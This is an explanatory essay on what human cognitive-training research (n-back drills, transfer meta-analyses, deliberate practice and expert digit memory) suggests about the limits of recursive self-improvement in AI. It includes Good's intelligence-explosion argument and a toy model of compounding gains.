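# What attempts to train human thinking suggest about the limits of AI self-improvement

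## Self-improvement in people and in machines

Self-improvement is a learner's attempt to raise its own abilities or, more ambitiously, its ability to learn. People have long tried to do both through memory drills, deliberate practice, lessons in planning and checking their own study, and forecasting courses. Many of these programmes improve what people practise and little else. AI systems have now begun to take part in their own improvement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Some researchers expect each improvement from such work to speed up the next until AI progress becomes explosive, while others expect the gains to shrink with each round. The human evidence is relevant to this dispute only to the extent that the obstacles people faced come from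 learning itself rather than from having a human brain and a human life.

### Terms from the study of human training

Metacognition means knowing about, monitoring and steering one's own thinking and learning. The psychologist John Flavell set out the idea in a 1979 article. For example, a student three weeks before an exam knows that she forgets formulas within days (knowledge), finds from a practice paper that she still cannot do integrals (monitoring), and drops tomorrow's reading to work on them (control). A teaching guide, ASCB's *Definitions, Underpinnings, and Benefits*, distinguishes mnemonic tools, which help students remember the content, from metacognitive tools, which help them monitor or control their learning accurately. A rhyme for the order of the planets is an example of the first, and guessing one's score before marking a practice paper is an example of the second.

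Transfer is the spread of training from one skill to another. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) defines near transfer as transfer to a closely related domain, such as from algebra to geometry, and far transfer as transfer to a loosely related one, such as from algebra to Chinese. The distinction is qualitative and some cases are ambiguous, but the common ones are easy to classify. For example, in a 2-back task a person watches a series of items and reports whenever one matches the item two places earlier. If practice at this improves performance on a 3-back task, that is near transfer, and if it raises the person's score on an IQ test, that is far transfer.

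Researchers report such gains as an effect size, the difference between the average scores of a trained and an untrained group, measured in standard deviations. IQ tests usually have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a 3-point lead for the trained group is an effect size of 0.2.

The measured effect of training can depend on what the control group does. Children who get music lessons also get a teacher's attention and a reason to expect improvement. If the control group gets nothing, the effects of attention and expectation can be mistaken for an effect of music. To prevent this, an active control group does some other plausible activity, such as drama lessons. For far transfer from music training in children, Gobet and Sala report an average effect of 0.19 across studies with any kind of control group. The average is −0.02 when they include only studies with active control groups and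 correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

### How a language model is trained, and what training leaves alone

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Developers first run the program on enormous amounts of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that did. Grammar, facts and some reasoning all help with prediction, so the model learns a good deal of each. Developers then usually train it to imitate worked examples. After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that can be scored, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and the algorithm adjusts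 the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Whatever supplies the score is called a verifier, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, a teacher or a model's own judgement.

All of this improves a skill. The improvement procedure is separate and consists of the code, data, scoring rules and human decisions that produced the change. For a schoolchild, long division is the skill, and the lessons and study habits are the procedure. A child can master long division without getting any better at studying.

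In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) apply the human concept of metacognition to machines. They call it extrinsic when humans design a fixed learning loop, and intrinsic when the system itself evaluates and adapts how it learns. They argue that lasting improvement across many domains requires the intrinsic kind. One of their cases is STaR, a 2022 method in which a model attempts problems, trains on the written reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. The model gets better, but the loop stays as its designers wrote it. Another is Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft. It selects its next task based on the skills it has acquired, but its method for acquiring each skill never changes. Their evidence is three case studies, and they say the hypothesis still needs systematic tests.

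### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the classic argument that a machine could take over its own improvement procedure. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good also thought that building the first such machine would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

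*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) recasts this argument as a chain. It begins with the first machine more intelligent than any human, and so more intelligent than its makers. If it is significantly more intelligent than they are, it can build something significantly more intelligent than anything they could build. The same holds for the machine it builds, and so on. The argument depends almost entirely on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish (a 10% gain makes possible a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after), or because more intelligent systems are not better designers.

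The argument requires only that some capacity, such as programming ability, helps a system build successors with more of that capacity. It does not require a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities will rise only as far as they correlate with that capacity. Chalmers leaves these correlations open, but considers one likelier for calculation than for wisdom. Psychologists would recognise this as a question of far transfer.

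### One name, several meanings

The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising the term and plausibly with coining it. There is little agreement on what it covers. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reviewed 28 publications from Good onwards and found that most of their terms appeared only once. The definitions share the idea that a system's gains make it better at producing further gains. They differ on how strong the effect must be and how much of the work people may still do.

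*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the broadest definition of recursive self-improvement, which includes cases where humans do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon peter out. Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* requires the system to improve its ability to make improvements, because otherwise it would make only steady, linear gains. Nathan Lambert sets a stricter test in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, which requires that the loop be closed, that each generation yield bigger improvements than the last, and that friction not slow the process. Lambert thinks that AI development will fail this test, and calls what is happening "lossy" self-improvement.

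Other writers define the term by autonomy. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement, and adds, "We are not there yet." *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), published on the news site Axios, gives much the same definition. Cunningham records that Jack Clark, a co-author of the Anthropic piece, has distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the speed-ups compound.

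So when Claude writes four-fifths of a company's code, recursive self-improvement is under way by the Forethought definition but has not begun by Anthropic's. The strength of the feedback and its autonomy can also vary independently. A fully automated laboratory could find less each year than the year before, while a laboratory under human direction could keep speeding up. For this reason, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, stopped using the term in a technical sense. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Economists turn this question into a formal condition on the strength of each link in the loop.

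It is also unclear what "self" means in "self-improvement", a question Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate very different ambitions, from a model that revises one answer to systems that conduct AI research. At the leading companies, the self looks more like an organisation than a program. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's staff use coding agents all day, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

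### A toy sum

A hypothetical example shows why strength matters so much. Suppose a first round of training gains 10 points and each later round gains *k* times as much as the one before. The second round gains 10*k*, the third 10*k*², and so on. The gains after the first add up to *k* times the total gain *S*, so *S* = 10 + *kS*, which gives *S* = 10/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1.

| Share passed on (*k*) | Gains in the first four rounds | Total after ten rounds | Eventual total |
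|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 (rounded) | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 | 159 | no limit |

If a learner gains 10 points in the first round and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before, raising that multiple from 0 to 0.5 doubles the total gain, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes the limit on it. Early results are a poor guide to whether there is a limit. After three rounds, a learner with a multiple of 0.9 has gained about 27 points and one with a multiple of 1.1 has gained about 33. A noisy test could easily hide that difference, even though the first learner's total gain will never pass 100 points and the second's will grow indefinitely.

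Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the same letter in a comparison with nuclear physics, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the first self-sustaining man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky offers the comparison as a simple starting point and explicitly not as an argument by analogy. The case for a high *k* in AI rests on a machine's ability to rework its own hardware and algorithms.

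The sum doesn't account for how long each round takes. If every round takes a year, a *k* of 1.1 gives exponential growth, like money at 10% annual interest, and capability never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the general point that capability can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time each round takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

### What compounding requires

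The sum's largest simplification is treating *k* as constant, since in practice something has to maintain it. First, the gain must extend to the improvement procedure. Someone who gets better at 2-back but no better at choosing or carrying out their own training has a *k* of 0, however large the first gain was. Good's definition guarantees that this condition is met, because a machine that surpasses people at everything surpasses them at design. Nothing guarantees this for existing systems. Interconnects calls it "a big leap" from models that improve at some things to models that are better at building themselves.

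The learner must also be able to tell a gain from a loss. Suppose that half of all proposed changes add a point and half remove one. With a perfect verifier, the learner keeps only the good changes and gains half a point per proposal on average. A verifier that is right three times in four accepts some bad changes and rejects some good ones, so the average gain drops to a quarter of a point. If the verifier is right only half the time, the average gain is zero, no matter how many proposals the learner produces. Liu and van der Schaar cite work on language models in which fixed self-improvement loops become less effective as a model's ability to produce answers grows faster than its ability to evaluate them. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) also lists measuring intelligence and testing new versions among the intrinsic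 difficulties of self-improvement.

Finally, further gains must not become harder faster than the learner improves. Good's "unquestionably" is weakest here, because a better designer may face a much harder design problem. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a case in which the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence after a time *T* then grows like *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than linearly, so the system would keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion. The post's author finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, as chess does, but acknowledges that nobody can know for sure.

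Gains can also become harder to get because one part of the work speeds up and the rest does not. OpenAI expects this in its own laboratories. As agents take over more of the research, it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and slow the rest of the work. It also expects that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

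## Working-memory training: drills meant to raise general ability

Working memory is the capacity to hold a few pieces of information in mind and use them, as a shopper does when adding up prices. People with more of it tend to score higher on intelligence tests and do better at school, according to *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity*. They also tend to have more fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on prior knowledge. A common explanation, given in *Enhancing Intelligence*, is that reasoning requires keeping several relations in mind at once, so the same limit on capacity constrains both abilities. If so, a few weeks of drills that raised this limit would improve people's reasoning and thereby help them learn other things.

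### The n-back drill

The best-known drill is the dual n-back. Every three seconds, a square appears for half a second in one of eight positions on a screen while a voice reads out one of eight letters. The trainee presses one key if the square is where it was *n* steps earlier, and another if the letter is the same as it was *n* steps earlier.

Suppose the letters are K, T, K, R, T. In a 2-back task, the third letter is a match because K also came two steps before it. In a 3-back task, the fifth letter is a match because T also came three steps before it. The trainee has to remember the last few letters and positions in order, compare each new pair with the correct earlier one, forget pairs that are no longer needed, and resist responding when a letter matches one that came one step too recently.

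The difficulty adjusts to the trainee's performance. In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) raised *n* by one after any block of trials in which a trainee got more than 90% right on both squares and letters, and lowered it by one when accuracy fell below 70%. Twenty blocks took a little over half an hour.

### The 2008 claim

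Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that this drill raised fluid intelligence, and that more training raised it further. In *Single memory training task improves overall problem-solving intelligence*, Yong (2008) explains that half of the 70 students recruited trained for about half an hour a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, while the other half did no training. Before and after, all the students took a test of matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker picks the missing shape that completes the pattern in a grid. Both groups improved, but the untrained students improved only about half as much as the trained ones. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training explained 7% of the variation in test performance.

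Jaeggi thought the drill worked where others had failed because its difficulty kept changing, so trainees could never settle into a simple strategy. Companies soon built the task into commercial brain-training programs.

The result was weaker than it looked. Redick and colleagues point out that the 70 students came from four separate experiments, some with only seven or eight people per group. The 8-day group took a different puzzle test from the others, and the 19-day group had twice as long for its test as the 12-day and 17-day groups. The students who trained for 8 or 12 days did not gain significantly more than their controls. The apparent effect of dose therefore comes from comparing results on different tests with different time limits.

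Moody (2009), in *Can intelligence be increased by training on a task of working memory?*, objected to the time limits. The puzzle test that most of the students took has 29 items in order of difficulty and normally allows 45 minutes. The students had only ten minutes, so most never reached the hard items, and the test mainly measured how fast they solved easy ones. Moody also noted that half of the drill was remembering where a square had appeared in a grid, which is close to what a matrix puzzle requires, so some of the supposed far transfer may have been near transfer.

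### Better-controlled trials

Redick and colleagues gave 24 people 20 sessions of dual n-back and compared them with 20 people who did no training and 29 who did 20 sessions of visual search. In the search task, trainees looked for an F among Es and Ts and reported which way it faced, and the array of letters grew as they improved. The task was a good comparison because it was demanding and took as long as the n-back, but earlier studies had found that skill at visual search did not depend on working memory. Everyone took 17 tests at the start, halfway through and at the end, including eight of fluid intelligence and three of multitasking.

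Of the 24 n-back trainees, 22 reached a higher *n* in their last session than in their first. But the trainees gained no more than the other participants on the 17 tests, even on two other kinds of working-memory task, such as recalling the last few letters of a rapid series. Three of the fluid-intelligence tests left little room for improvement because scores were already near the maximum at the start, but the other tests did not have this problem.

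*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes a similar trial, which compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of an attention-tracking task. Six months later, the trainees were still better at the drill but no better at anything else. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues trained people on a different kind of task, in which they memorised items while doing other mental work. The trainees improved on similar tasks with new materials but not on fluid intelligence.

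Trials of this size can rule out the large effects that the early reports suggested, but not small ones. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) report in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* that the median group in this literature has about 20 people. A study would need about 175 per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

### What the pooled trials found

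Sala and colleagues therefore pooled the trials in a second-order meta-analysis, which averages the results of earlier meta-analyses. It covered 14 meta-analyses, with 332 samples and 21,968 participants. Of these samples, 99 tested near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks. The other 233 tested far transfer from working-memory training, video games, music, chess and exergames (video games that involve physical exercise). Gobet and Sala give the far-transfer results both as the studies reported them and after including only comparisons with active control groups and correcting for publication bias.

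| Training and trainees | Samples before correction | Far transfer before correction | Far transfer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 25 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 18 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Working memory, adults | 44 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Working memory, older adults | 32 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 32 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
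| Other video games, adults | 16 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Video games, older adults | 10 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Music, children | 36 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 9 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Exergames, older adults | 11 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| All programmes | 233 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.12 is a little under two IQ points. The effect disappears after correction, although the corrected chess figure comes from only three samples.

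Averages from small studies differ by luck even when the true effects are identical, so music's higher average in the uncorrected column does not show that it works better than action games. Gobet and Sala calculate that luck alone should give the ten uncorrected averages a variance of about 0.0024. The actual variance was 0.0013, so the programmes differed less than expected by chance. Gobet and Sala therefore treat all ten as estimates of a single effect.

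The evidence was much stronger for near transfer, meaning improvement on tasks similar to those trained. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), an earlier analysis of children's training, Sala and Gobet found that working-memory drills improved performance on other memory tasks, with effect sizes of 0.46 against passive controls and 0.44 against active ones. In *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (2024), Syed, Lum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.34 on working memory across drills, mindfulness, exercise and video games, with no method clearly better than the others.

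### How a weak control group creates an effect

When the control group does nothing, only the trainees have a reason to expect improvement, and people can believe they have improved when tests find no gain. In the trial by Redick and colleagues, ten of 23 n-back trainees said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of the 49 other participants. One trainee reported being better at multitasking, but the researchers had measured multitasking in three ways and found no benefit.

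A control activity must do more than fill the time. A laboratory in Padua published more than ten studies of one working-memory program for older adults, and nearly all reported medium to large effects on near and far transfer. The control participants in these studies often filled in biographical questionnaires. Another study compared the same program with adaptive visual search and found only small near transfer and no far transfer.

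Gobet and Sala estimate that placebo effects add at most 0.15 to 0.20 to far transfer in working-memory studies, and that publication bias adds 0.05 to 0.10. Together these could account for the entire average effect before correction. But placebo effects do not appear in every study. Gobet and Sala found none in video-game training. In the trial by Redick and colleagues, the n-back group did no better than people who received no training, perhaps because the experimenters never told participants that they were in a training study.

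### The case for the defence

Many researchers in the field reject the verdict. In 2014 a group of scientists wrote in an open letter that there was no compelling evidence that brain games reduce or reverse cognitive decline. In response, 133 scientists and therapists wrote that certain programs do improve everyday cognition. Au, Buschkuehl and colleagues titled their 2016 reply to critics *There is no convincing evidence that working memory training is NOT effective*, which puts the burden of proof on the critics. In a later analysis, Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. If they are right, the correction that removes most of the effect is unnecessary. Gobet and Sala answer that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer, where placebo effects are small anyway, with far transfer.

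In *Improving Methodological Standards in Behavioral Interventions for Cognitive Enhancement*, Green, Bavelier and colleagues (2019) argued on behalf of 48 training researchers that "brain training" is not a useful category, because each type of training is different and will have its own pattern of effects. They also argued that uneven methods make results hard to compare, and they wanted better standards and more funding. Gobet and Sala reply that researchers can test whether the programmes differ, and that the variance calculation found no difference. That calculation is strong evidence that no programme is much better than the rest. It is weaker evidence against small differences, because each average has a standard error of about 0.05 and a programme with a true effect of that size would not stand out.

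A recent meta-analysis points to such a difference. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated n-back and similar drills, which make people keep updating what they remember, from span drills, which mostly make them store it. Far transfer was 0.12 for the updating drills and 0.01 for the span drills, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The main estimates combine active and passive controls, and 0.12 is also the average that Gobet and Sala got before correction, so it could be a small real effect or the same artefact. Longer training did not produce more transfer between memory tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the dose effect reported in 2008.

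Some individual trials with active controls also find benefits. In *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026), six sessions appeared to help children with exact calculation but not with estimation. *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* (2026) reports that trained older adults got better at remembering to carry out regular tasks, such as taking medication after breakfast. Both papers attribute the gains to overlap between the drill and the task that improved, so even these results don't show a rise in general ability.

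Commercial programs have a poorer record. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) reviewed 50 studies of Cogmed, one of the best-known programs, and found far transfer close to zero. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (Fransen, 2024) describes a review in which only one study had tested whether commercial cognitive training improved a sporting skill. In that study, coaches rated nine trained footballers as better passers than before, but not better dribblers or shooters.

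### Schooling

The best evidence that teaching can raise intelligence scores comes from ordinary schools. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants and estimated that an extra year of education adds roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would be misleading. To deal with this, some of the studies took account of earlier test scores, some used changes in the school-leaving age, and some compared children whose birthdays fell just either side of the cut-off for a school year.

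Psychologists disagree about what those points mean. An intelligence test combines several subtests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, and general ability is whatever makes people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Schooling might raise this common factor, or it might raise scores on some subtests individually. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) compared these possibilities using data from about 1,100 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and a set of tests at around 70. In the model that fitted best, education improved specific skills but not the common factor. The study covers a single cohort and relies on a comparison of statistical models, so it does not settle the question. It does show that a higher IQ score is not by itself evidence of higher general ability.

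### Why the drills stay narrow

The oldest explanation, which is still the leading one, is that training in one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed it in 1901. Sala and colleagues give the example that studying analytic geometry should help a student learn calculus, because the subjects overlap, but studying Latin sentence structure should not. Chess fits this explanation, since a strong player knows tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces and hardly any of that knowledge applies outside chess. Strong players do score higher on intelligence tests, but Sala and Gobet think this is mostly because intelligent people are more likely to take up the game and excel at it.

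Hopes for working-memory training may rest on the same mistake about cause and effect. Redick and colleagues note that working memory and fluid intelligence share about half their variance, which leaves plenty of room for one to improve without the other. Even the shared half need not respond to training. Rode, Robson and colleagues (2014), in *Is Working Memory Training Effective?*, gave 156 third-graders about 17 sessions of training while 126 others had ordinary lessons. Children who did well at the drill also tended to do well at school, but training improved schoolwork very little. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* reports the same pattern for verbal analogies.

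Trainees may also improve by finding tricks that suit the task. One person in the trial by Redick and colleagues reached 10-back, and recommended grouping items in threes and picturing each letter inside its square. Neither trick helps much with a matrix puzzle. A student known as SF used a trick of this kind to learn to recall very long strings of digits. But tricks can't be the whole explanation, because trainees who got stuck at low levels reported much the same strategies as those who reached high ones.

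Shared elements don't explain everything either, since overlap alone would make two tasks help each other equally. Fu and colleagues found that updating drills improved performance on span tasks by 0.18, while span drills improved updating by only 0.05. They suggest that a demanding task exercises everything an easier one needs, but not the other way round. The difference was again just short of significance, and was clearest in children.

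### What this means for compounding

Working-memory training was a direct attempt to improve the abilities people use to learn, and the best estimate of its effect on broader abilities is close to zero, which corresponds to a *k* near 0 in the toy sum. Most trials measured reasoning rather than the speed of later learning, so this conclusion is partly an inference, though the results of Rode and colleagues in schools also support it.

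Schooling suggests that a narrow skill can lead to further improvement if later learning uses it, whether or not general ability rises. A child who learns to read can then learn from books, and one who has mastered arithmetic can start on algebra. Almost no later learning uses the n-back in this way. Programming is an obvious candidate for such a skill in AI, since people build and train AI systems largely by writing programs.

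## Deliberate practice: how experts improve and where gains stop

Working-memory drills are meant to improve particular skills by raising a general capacity. People who become exceptionally good at something usually work on the skill itself, often for ten years or more. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) gives the standard account of how they do it. It calls the most effective kind of training deliberate practice, and argues that the amount people have done largely explains differences in their performance, even among the elite. Its description of how practice works has held up better than its claim about how much of the difference in performance practice explains.

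### What deliberate practice involves

In deliberate practice, the learner works with full attention on something they can't yet do well, finds out at once how each attempt went, and tries again. Ideally a teacher chooses the task, diagnoses the errors and decides when to move on to something harder. For example, a violinist who stumbles over a fast passage might slow it down, listen for the note that goes wrong, change the fingering and repeat the passage until it is clean.

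Ordinary experience rarely provides these conditions. Ericsson and colleagues give the example of a baseball batter, who may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, perhaps one or two of which test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the batter gets several hundred. People at work also stick to methods they trust rather than experiment, because mistakes and missed deadlines have serious consequences. Experienced users of a computer program, for example, often rely on a small set of commands and never learn the faster ones.

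Feedback is useful only if the learner can interpret it. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, describe musicians comparing the sound they want with the sound they have just made. They cite a study that filmed children aged seven to nine practising alone. The children could not recognise their own mistakes, so they played the piece through a few times and hardly improved. They lacked a working verifier, a role a teacher fills until pupils can judge their own playing by ear.

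This kind of practice is also tiring. Ericsson and colleagues cite training studies in which extra practice helped less after two hours a day and hardly at all after four. This limit is one reason it takes at least a decade to reach international level in most fields.

### How SF learned to recall 79 digits

The idea grew out of an experiment on memory. Most people can repeat back about seven random digits, and so could SF, a college student, when he started. An experimenter read out one digit per second and SF repeated them in order. If he got them all right, the next string was one digit longer, and if not, it was one digit shorter. Chase and Ericsson (1979) reported that after 18 months and slightly over 200 hours he was averaging 70 digits. He eventually reached 79, according to Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

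At first SF repeated the digits to himself. Within five sessions he was setting aside one or two groups of three and repeating only the last few digits. Then he began turning the groups into running times, since he was a good long-distance runner and knew many of them. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later added ages and dates for digits that made no sense as times, remembering 893 as a very old man of 89.3. Each code replaced three or four unrelated digits with one thing he already knew.

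The codes don't explain the whole feat. A person who can hold seven items, each worth four digits, should get stuck at 28 digits, but SF got stuck at 18, when he had trouble keeping more than three or four groups in order. He solved this by deciding before each string to divide it into two groups of four digits, then two groups of three, then a few digits to repeat to himself. When he could no longer keep the groups in order this way, he split them into subgroups and began to improve again.

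Chase and Ericsson call such a plan a retrieval structure, a set of fixed places in long-term memory that each lead back to whatever the learner has stored there. As part of their evidence, they gave SF one group and asked which group came before or after it. He took 4.4 seconds on average when the two groups belonged to the same cluster and 10 seconds when they did not.

Two other trainees' results suggest that the method mattered, though three people, including SF, are too few to prove it. One, also a runner, learned SF's system from the experimenters and after about 75 hours was ahead of SF at the same stage. The other worked alone for about 100 hours and invented codes based on dates and times of day, such as 9365342 for 3:42 in the afternoon on 3 September 1965. She never devised a retrieval structure, levelled off at about 18 digits and eventually gave up. *Mnemonic training for the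 acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes a later programme that taught two people with average spans both a set of codes and a retrieval structure, then trained them on strings of 80 to 90 digits.

SF's short-term memory did not grow. He never used a code longer than five digits and almost never repeated more than six digits to himself at once. After he had practiced for three months, the experimenters switched from digits to letters for one session, and his span fell back to about six consonants.

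Other experts seem to get around the limits of short-term memory in similar ways. In a later report, Chase and Ericsson mention telegraph operators who could write down Morse code while staying 15 to 20 words behind. Chess players recognise familiar arrangements of pieces, so a strong player can remember a position from a real game after a brief look but does no better than anyone else when the pieces are randomly rearranged. Richman, Staszewski and Simon (1995) built a computer model based on an extended version of this explanation, and it reproduced in detail how one expert recalled long strings of digits.

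### Diminishing returns and plateaus

When people repeat a simple task with good feedback, they get faster according to the power law of practice. If the first attempt takes *a* seconds, the *N*th takes about *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup> seconds, where *b* measures how quickly the person improves. If *b* is 0.3, the time halves with every tenfold increase in practice, so a task that takes 60 seconds at first takes about 30 seconds on the tenth attempt and 15 on the hundredth.

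| Attempt | Time taken | Average saving per attempt since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60 seconds | |
| 10th | 30 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| 100th | 15 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| 1,000th | 7.5 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| 10,000th | 3.75 seconds | 0.0004 seconds |

The saving per attempt in each row is a twentieth of that in the row before. The learner keeps improving, but soon has little reason to continue. This happens when practice improves a skill but the way of practising stays the same.

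Changing methods can restart the gains. In *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* (1998), Delaney, Reder and colleagues argue that the power law applies to each strategy separately rather than to the task as a whole. In mental arithmetic, for instance, a new strategy often replaces several steps with a single fact recalled from memory. Suppose that after 1,000 attempts the learner in the table switches to a method that takes 20 seconds at first and improves at the same rate. The new method is slower than the old one for about 25 attempts, so someone with a deadline may not stick with it long enough to benefit. By the hundredth attempt it takes 5 seconds, which the old method would not have reached until nearly the 4,000th.

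Many plateaus reflect a person's methods or lack of incentive rather than the limits of their ability. Studies of Morse operators in the 1890s found long periods without progress, but operators could end them by reorganising how they worked, and later research showed that better training avoided the plateaus altogether. Ericsson and colleagues describe typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks once their employer paid a bonus for it. Ericsson later wrote that just doing routine work proficiently may bring no further improvement. One study found that expert pianists in their fifties and sixties, who had practised alone for an average of about 58,000 hours, played no better than young experts who had done about 18,000. Ericsson and Harwell say that much of the older pianists' later practice only maintained what they could already do, though age may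 also have held them back.

Whole fields can keep improving after individuals level off, because teachers pass on better methods. The winning speed at the world typing championship rose from 82 words a minute in 1904 to 147 in 1923. Two of the greatest violinists of Tchaikovsky's day refused to play his violin concerto because they thought it unplayable, but it is now standard repertoire. Better equipment explains some of the records, but Ericsson and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to longer, harder and better-organised training. The training methods themselves improved over generations, although every new pupil still had to start from the beginning.

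### How much of the difference between people practice explains

The main evidence in the 1993 paper came from 30 violin students in West Berlin. Professors picked out ten who might become international soloists and ten who were good, and another ten came from a department with lower entry standards. All 30 reported how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin, and the better groups had practised more.

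Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study in Cleveland with 13 students per group. This time the interviewers did not know which group each student was in, and the students did not know the study's purpose.

| Group | Average hours alone by age 18, Berlin | Average hours alone by age 18, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
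| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland, the less accomplished students had again practised least, but the best students had not practised more than the good ones. Group differences in practice accounted for 26% of the variance, compared with 48% in Berlin. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Berlin one merges the best and good groups. The Cleveland students had also entered many more competitions, so they may have been better players overall, and practice may matter less at that level.

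"Variance" here means the spread in performance between people, and the share that practice explains is the square of the correlation between practice and performance. One study of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires found a correlation of 0.42, so practice explained about 18% of the variance. This share does not measure how much practice helps an individual. If every violinist had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, though they all needed it to learn to play.

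Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled 88 studies with about 11,000 participants in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (2014). Macnamara and colleagues published a *Corrigendum* in 2018, and Hambrick and colleagues give the corrected figures.

| Field | Variance explained, 2014 | Variance explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
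| Professions | less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions comes from only seven results from 321 people, including computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers, so it is too imprecise to show that practice is useless at work. Even the larger figures don't prove that practice caused the differences, because people who do well at something are more likely to keep at it.

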